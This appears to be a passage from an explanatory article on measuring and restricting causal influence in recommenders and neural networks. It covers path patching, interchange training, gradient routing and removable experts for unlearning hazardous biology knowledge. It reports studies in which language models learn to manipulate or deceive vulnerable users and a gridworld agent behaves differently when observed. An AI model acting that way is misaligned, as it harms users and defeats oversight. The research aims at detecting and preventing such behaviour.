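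Designers also need to predict these changes before they deploy a recommender. Carroll and colleagues trained a model of users on 7,500 simulated histories and used it both to train new recommenders and to evaluate them. The model correctly rated recommenders with a penalty above those without one. But its largest errors were for those without a penalty, which designers most need to detect, and these errors made them look much safer than they were. For a long-term recommender trained on the model without a penalty, it estimated a sum of 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. With the penalty, the estimate was 15.15 and the true figure was 15.52.

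### Measuring opinions and drawing the graph

Carroll and colleagues can't observe preferences directly, so they infer them from clicks, using an assumed formula for how people choose. In their test, a somewhat wrong formula did little damage. The wrong formula also predicted clicks less well, so designers might notice the error.

A better formula would not solve the whole problem, because "preferences" here means whatever explains a person's current choices. Someone who clicks on gambling adverts every night but wishes they didn't would count as preferring gambling adverts. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture long-term preferences.

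A person's *original* opinions are even harder to measure. The commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post notes that real recommenders have to model opinions using clicks from many users, so it is difficult to separate original opinions from those that recommendations have already influenced. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model only on posts offered individually, which would avoid this problem but leave much less data to learn from.

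If the graph is missing an arrow, influence can also remain along a path that designers believe they have cut. Suppose they estimate what a user's opinions would have been without a post by surveying similar people who never saw it. If those people talk to others who did see it, their opinions reflect the post too, so the supposed default depends on the agent's action.

### When training produces a different goal

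So far, we have assumed that the trained policy maximises its objective. But training can only favour policies that score well in the situations it covers, and those with equal scores there may behave differently elsewhere. *The Reasons that Agents Act* describes a recommender that gets a reward of 1 whenever a user watches something. Users watch comedies or dramas if these match their tastes, but they always watch addictive content. A policy that matches each user's taste and one that always shows addictive content both get a perfect score, so the score does not favour the helpful one.

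The same thing can happen with a path-specific objective. Suppose that in training, the posts with the most direct appeal are always the most polarising. A policy that picks appealing posts and one that picks polarising posts then make the same choices, so both maximise the objective, even though the objective does not reward polarising anyone. If the site later receives posts that are polarising but unappealing, the second policy will show them.

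Carey and colleagues discuss a well-known case of this kind in their tutorial. An agent learned to play a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and went to the end of the level. Because the coin's position never varied in training, the agent could not learn that it mattered for the reward. To avoid the same problem with a recommender, designers would need training examples of appealing posts that don't polarise people and polarising posts that don't appeal to them.

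A language model can also learn to manipulate people before any reward is involved. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), the simplest way this could happen is by imitating manipulative text from the internet. The habit could survive later training on an objective with no incentive to manipulate, as long as manipulating people doesn't lower the model's score.

When the objective does reward manipulation, the influence can be hard to detect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who were vulnerable to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

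An average measure of influence could easily miss this. If a model shifted the opinions of 2% of users by 10 points on some scale and did not affect the others, the average shift would be only 0.2 points. To find the problem, designers would have to know which people are most at risk and look at them separately.

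## Measuring and restricting pathways inside neural networks

So far, we have treated a trained policy as a single function from observations to actions. A neural network consists of many smaller functions, and developers can read or change any value that passes between them. They can therefore measure the routes by which an input affects the output. They can also try to train a network so that certain information stays on certain routes.

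### A transformer as a causal graph

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. This list, the residual stream, passes through a series of layers, and each layer adds something to it.

Two kinds of component make these additions. An attention head takes information from the streams of the current and earlier tokens and adds it to the current token's stream. An MLP, a small network of its own, works on each token's stream separately. If x is the stream that enters a layer with n heads, the layer calculates

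z = x + h₁(x) + … + hₙ(x)

x_next = z + MLP(z)

After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

These equations form a structural causal model with no random background terms, so the prompt determines every value. The x on its own in the first equation is a skip connection, which carries the stream past every head in the layer. For the effect of the prompt through one head, the stream is a recanting witness because it affects the output both through that head and around it. We can still compute this effect, as in a simulation, because we can run the network on two prompts and save every value.

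### Splicing two runs

Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run of a network with its value from a run on another input. A common test uses prompts such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", which should continue with "Anna". Researchers measure the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. They compare this clean prompt with a corrupted one that has three different names, so neither answer is right.

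Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt and M the output of one head. There are two ways to patch it:

- **Restoring:** run the corrupted prompt, but give the head its clean value. The gain is Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′).
- **Corrupting:** run the clean prompt, but give the head its corrupted value. The loss is Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)).

In both cases, the network recomputes everything downstream of the head.

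Patching a head changes every route that leaves it. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, show how to change a single route. Take a small network with two functions and two skip connections:

A = x + f₀(x)

Y = A + f₁(A)

Path patching copies the shared parts until each path has its own copy of the input:

Y = x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃))

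We can now give each of the four copies its clean or corrupted value. This is the same as recursive substitution, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the result is exactly Pearl's path-specific effect.

For example, let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = z², with x = 1 for the clean input and x = 0 for the corrupted one. The clean output is 1 + 2 + 9 = 12 and the corrupted output is 0. If we corrupt only the path through both functions, by setting x₃ = 0, the output falls to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, a loss of 8. If we restore only that path in the corrupted run, the output rises from 0 to 4. The two effects differ because f₁ squares the sum of its inputs, so the path's contribution depends on the value arriving by the skip connection.

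### Testing an explanation path by path

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test an explanation of how language models repeat earlier text. If a passage contains "Nathan" and then another "N", a model becomes much more confident that "athan" will follow. The simplest explanation involves two attention heads:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head records at "athan" that the token before it was "N".
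2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "N" looks for a token that came after an earlier "N", and copies it.

An induction head has three inputs that could each depend on other parts of the network: the query (what to match), the keys (what each earlier token is matched on) and the values (what the head would copy). The explanation specifies one kind of path for each input.

They tested it on a two-layer attention-only model. They used the real text for the named paths and unrelated text for all other paths into the two induction heads, then measured the absolute change in prediction error on each token, so that an increase on one token could not cancel a decrease on another. On their scale, 100% means no change, and 0% means the explanation does no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant.

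| Input to the induction heads | Simple explanation | With routes through other first-layer heads |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Keys | about 53% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The simple explanation of induction heads describes a real mechanism, but a network with only the paths in that explanation behaves quite differently from the original. Blocking only those paths would leave other routes into the induction heads open.

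### Restoring and corrupting measure different effects

Researchers often patch each head in turn and rank the heads by the result. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the ranking can depend heavily on the direction of patching. Restoring a head measures its pure indirect effect, which is Pearl's natural indirect effect. Corrupting it measures the total indirect effect, which adds the mediated interaction between the head and everything that bypasses it. (They use "natural indirect effect" for this larger quantity.)

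Suppose the output is 1 or 0 and depends on a head and one other component, both of which work on the clean prompt and fail on the corrupted one:

| | Gain from restoring the head | Loss from corrupting the head | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output needs both components | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Either component is enough | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A researcher who only restores heads would miss the head in the top row, and one who only corrupts them would miss the head in the bottom row.

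Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by both measures. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are the same, and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Choosing the right name, corrupted by swapping the names | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
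| Completing a range of years with a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Choosing the right name, corrupted by using three names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Choosing the right name, corrupted by using three names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a range of years with a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

They also prove that the interaction is no larger than the product of three quantities: how much the head's output differs between the prompts, how much the rest of the stream differs at that point, and how sharply the later layers curve. If the later layers were linear between the two prompts, the interaction would be zero. The bound helps explain the high correlation for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural.

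But comparing similar prompts can miss important heads. Swapping the two names leaves one of them repeated, so a head that detects repetition may behave the same way on both prompts. The corruption ranking places all four induction heads outside the top 26 when the names are swapped, but places one of them second when three different names are used. Agreement between the two measures therefore doesn't show that a researcher chose good prompts.

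Tests on artificial networks can hide the problem too. Researchers often check their methods on transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from short pieces of code, because they know exactly how these networks work. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of them and found no interaction in 99. In the other 30, they found none in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. Tracr keeps each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, so a component's effect usually just adds to the effects of the others. A patching method can therefore do well on such networks and still give misleading rankings in GPT-2.

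### Backup heads

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues had earlier identified 26 of them as the circuit for choosing the right name. Three name mover heads copy that name to the output, while other heads find the repeated name and steer the name movers away from it. Two negative name movers push the model towards the wrong answer. The circuit also includes backup heads, some of which contributed little until Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers.

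Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. One name mover, the head numbered 9 in layer 9, has the largest effect of all 144 heads when restored, raising the logit difference by 2.58. Corrupting it lowers the difference by only 0.29, which puts it in 12th place. Some other heads change what they contribute when all three name movers are corrupted:

| Head | Contribution with name movers working | Contribution with name movers corrupted |
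|---|---|---|
| Backup, layer 10, head 2 | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| Backup, layer 11, head 2 | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| Negative name mover, layer 10, head 7 | −1.25 | +0.27 |

The first head takes over some of the work, while the other two switch from opposing the right answer to supporting it. All three changes make up for part of what the name movers contributed. Much of an unwanted behaviour could therefore remain even after a developer completely blocks its strongest route.

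Scores for single heads are a poor way to find backups. Wang and colleagues considered four of the backup heads especially similar to name movers. All four have negative interactions, as we would expect if they duplicated the name movers' work, but three of them contribute about the same whether or not the name movers are working. The backup in the top row of the table does respond, but its interaction is only −0.07. Researchers have to patch heads at the same time to discover which ones replace one another.

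Patching a larger group of heads can also have a smaller effect. Corrupting the 26 circuit heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68, because the effect of the other 118 heads depends on the state of the circuit. Corrupting those heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is working, so they help, but *raises* it by 1.08 when the circuit is already corrupted, so in that case they must have been pushing the output towards the wrong name. The same pattern occurred in 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

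### Exact effects and uncertain contributions

For a given network and pair of prompts, patching gives the network's exact output when activations from one prompt's run are inserted into the other's. But describing that result as one component's contribution requires some assumptions.

Whether restoring or corrupting gives the pure effect depends on which prompt is treated as the reference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the corrupted prompt, so restoring gives the pure effect and corrupting includes the interaction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the clean prompt, so corrupting gives the pure effect and restoring includes the interaction. The same choice arises between starting and stopping a drug, where the effect through the mediator was 3 in one case and 7 in the other. Neither restoring nor corrupting isolates what a head does regardless of the rest of the network.

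An average effect can also differ greatly from the effect on an individual prompt. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompts was larger than the size of its average. The effects of single heads also need not add up to the effect of a group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the group effect also includes an interaction for every combination of two or more heads, which for 26 heads means about 67 million interactions.

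They recommend studying the interactions instead of trying to remove them. A positive interaction can reveal a head that matters only when others are working, and a negative one can reveal heads with overlapping roles. But their interpretation relied on Wang and colleagues having already worked out what most of these heads do. The same numbers would be harder to interpret in an unfamiliar network.

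### Training on spliced runs

Developers can also use patching during training, to make a network keep particular information in a particular place. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, call their method interchange intervention training. It has four steps:

1. Write a simple causal model of the task and match each of its intermediate variables with a part of the network.
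2. Run the network on two inputs and replace one of these parts in the first run with its value from the second.
3. Make the same replacement in the causal model.
4. Train the network to give the causal model's answer.

If the network relied on a route around the chosen part, it would give the wrong answer in some of the spliced runs. The share of spliced runs that give the right answer, called the interchange intervention accuracy, therefore tests for such leakage. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the training error is zero for every splice, the network and the causal model respond to the splices in the same way.

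They illustrate this with a tiny network that should output "true" only if both its inputs are 1:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. In the causal model, h₁ should depend only on x₁, and h₂ only on x₂. But suppose we run the network on (1, 1) and replace h₁ with its value from (1, 0). Since x₁ is 1 in both runs, the answer should still be "true". But h₁ + h₂ is now 0.45 + 0.55 = 1, so the network outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible splices fail this way, for an accuracy of 81.25%.

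After one training step on such a splice, all 32 give the right answer, but the unwanted connections are still there, with weight 0.05. The step increased the other weights and lowered the threshold, so the leak no longer changes any answers. Perfect accuracy on this test therefore shows only that any leak doesn't change the final answer in the splices tested, not that there is no leak.

A larger experiment used grids of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the other three the network should name. Geiger and colleagues left certain digits out of certain positions in training, then tested the network on grids that included them:

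| Training | Right answers on new grids | Interchange accuracy on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.60% |
| Extra grids made by swapping digits | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.93% | 94.85% |

Much of the benefit depended on splices that moved a digit's representation from one position to another. Without them, the network got 0.09% of the new grids right.

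Extra training examples did nearly as well in this experiment, but not in a second one, where the network had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. There, extra examples taught the network to answer perfectly, but its interchange accuracy stayed very low. Interchange training brought both measures close to 100%. A network can therefore behave exactly as intended while information travels through it by routes the designer didn't intend.

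The method requires a causal model of the task, and people seldom have one for everything a language model does. It can still be useful for a single variable if designers can say what the output should be when that variable changes.

### Controlling which weights learn

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to control where a network stores what it learns. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the error would change if the weight changed. Gradient routing multiplies some gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. If the mask is zero for most of the network, the example can change only the remaining part. Developers can delete that part after training.

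The masks don't affect how the network calculates its output, so every part of it still influences every answer during training. The method blocks a route from data to weights, whereas activation patching changes a route from one activation to another.

Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They used masks to store the digits 0–4 in one half of these numbers and 5–9 in the other. To check for leakage, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct every digit from the second half alone. It could reconstruct 5–9, but gave almost the same picture for all examples of 0–4. This failure is only indirect evidence that the second half lacks information about 0–4, since a different decoder might recover some.

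For a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, they chose 20 tokens related to viruses, such as "RNA" and "vaccine", and restricted what the model learned from them to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting these units damaged the whole model, raising its error more on ordinary text than on hazardous biology text. They therefore trained it briefly on ordinary text, then gave it two biology examples to see how easily it would recover. Afterward, its error on biology text was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary text. The biology increase was still 0.171 when they excluded the 20 chosen tokens from the measurement, so the deletion had affected more than those words.

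They call this wider effect absorption. If labelled examples create a useful feature in one part of the network, unlabelled examples on the same subject can use that feature too, so the network is less likely to learn it again elsewhere. This gives gradient routing an advantage over filtering harmful documents out of the training data, because the documents a filter misses can create features in any part of the network.

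They also applied the method to an agent that moves around a small grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The designers want the agent to reach the diamond, but they can only sometimes see which square it reached. Ordinary training penalised reaching the ghost when the designers could see the outcome, and rewarded reaching either square when they couldn't. The agent learned to avoid the ghost when observed, and to go to the ghost when unobserved if it was nearby.

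In the alternative version, the agent had two modules. When the designers could see the result, they updated only the module for the square the agent had reached. After training, they used only the diamond module. With 5% of squares observed, this method did about as well as the others did with six times as many. Cloud and colleagues caution that the setting is very simple, and that another agent might not behave coherently after a module is deleted.

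### Measuring leakage

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tightens the restriction with selective gradient masking. This method reserves some attention heads and MLP units in every layer for the knowledge to be removed. Documents labelled as containing that knowledge can update only the reserved weights. For some of the other documents, the method switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. This addresses a weakness of removing a component after training, when other parts may depend on it.

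They measured leakage by training small models on English and Spanish stories, with some of the Spanish stories left unlabelled, and then deleting the part of each model reserved for Spanish. In one experiment, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, its Spanish was as good as that of an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 965,000 divided by 144 million, or about 0.7%. By the same measure, filtering has a leakage of 100%, since everything the filter misses has its full effect on the model.

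In the largest model Shilov and colleagues used for this test, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, which they see as encouraging for larger ones, but even their largest was far smaller than the models companies release.

They also tested how quickly a model could relearn. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. They then retrained it on a mixture of biology and other articles until its biology was as good as that of a model with nothing removed:

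| Method | Retraining steps needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

RMU scrambles a trained model's internal activations on the unwanted text. The model recovered quickly, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still there. Gradient masking was as hard to reverse as the stricter filter, but it made training on everything else about 5% less efficient. Gradient masking also can't stop someone from putting the missing information in the prompt.

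*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several kinds of knowledge. It adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject and uses the labels on the training data to decide which modules to update. The developer can then switch on different modules for different users.

### Moving knowledge into removable experts

These forms of gradient routing train a model from the beginning. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues instead modify a finished mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The method adds eight new experts to every layer, copied from those used more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts and the router, while ordinary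 text updates the original experts and the router, with the new experts switched off.

They used a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing would score 25%. For a model called Intern-S2, the results were:

| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 83.4% |
| After moving the knowledge, with the new experts in place | 79.4% |
| With the same number of randomly chosen original experts removed | 78.9% |
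| With the new experts removed | 64.3% |
| After cleaning up the remaining weights with RMU | 29.6% |

The new experts matter much more than randomly chosen ones, but removing them left the model performing well above chance. Most of the drop in performance came from the clean-up, which is conventional unlearning.

The order of these steps affects how much the new experts seem to contribute. Before the clean-up, removing them lowered the score by 15.1 points. Afterwards, putting them back raised the score by 32.3 points, from 29.6% to 61.9%. As with the backup heads, the experts looked less important while other parts of the model could do the same work.

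Jin and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge would return during 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, from which they had removed the life-science material:

| Model | Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2 | RMU alone | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| Intern-S2 | Removable experts | 29.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | Removable experts | 32.4% | 42.8% |

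Removable experts did much better than RMU alone, though Intern-S2 still regained 25 points after fine-tuning on material that contained no life science. But Jin and colleagues put the new experts back before this fine-tuning and removed them afterwards, so the experts could absorb anything the model learned about the hazardous subject during training. Someone who downloaded the public version would have to fine-tune it without those experts. These figures therefore show what happens when the developer continues training, not how well the removal would survive training by others.
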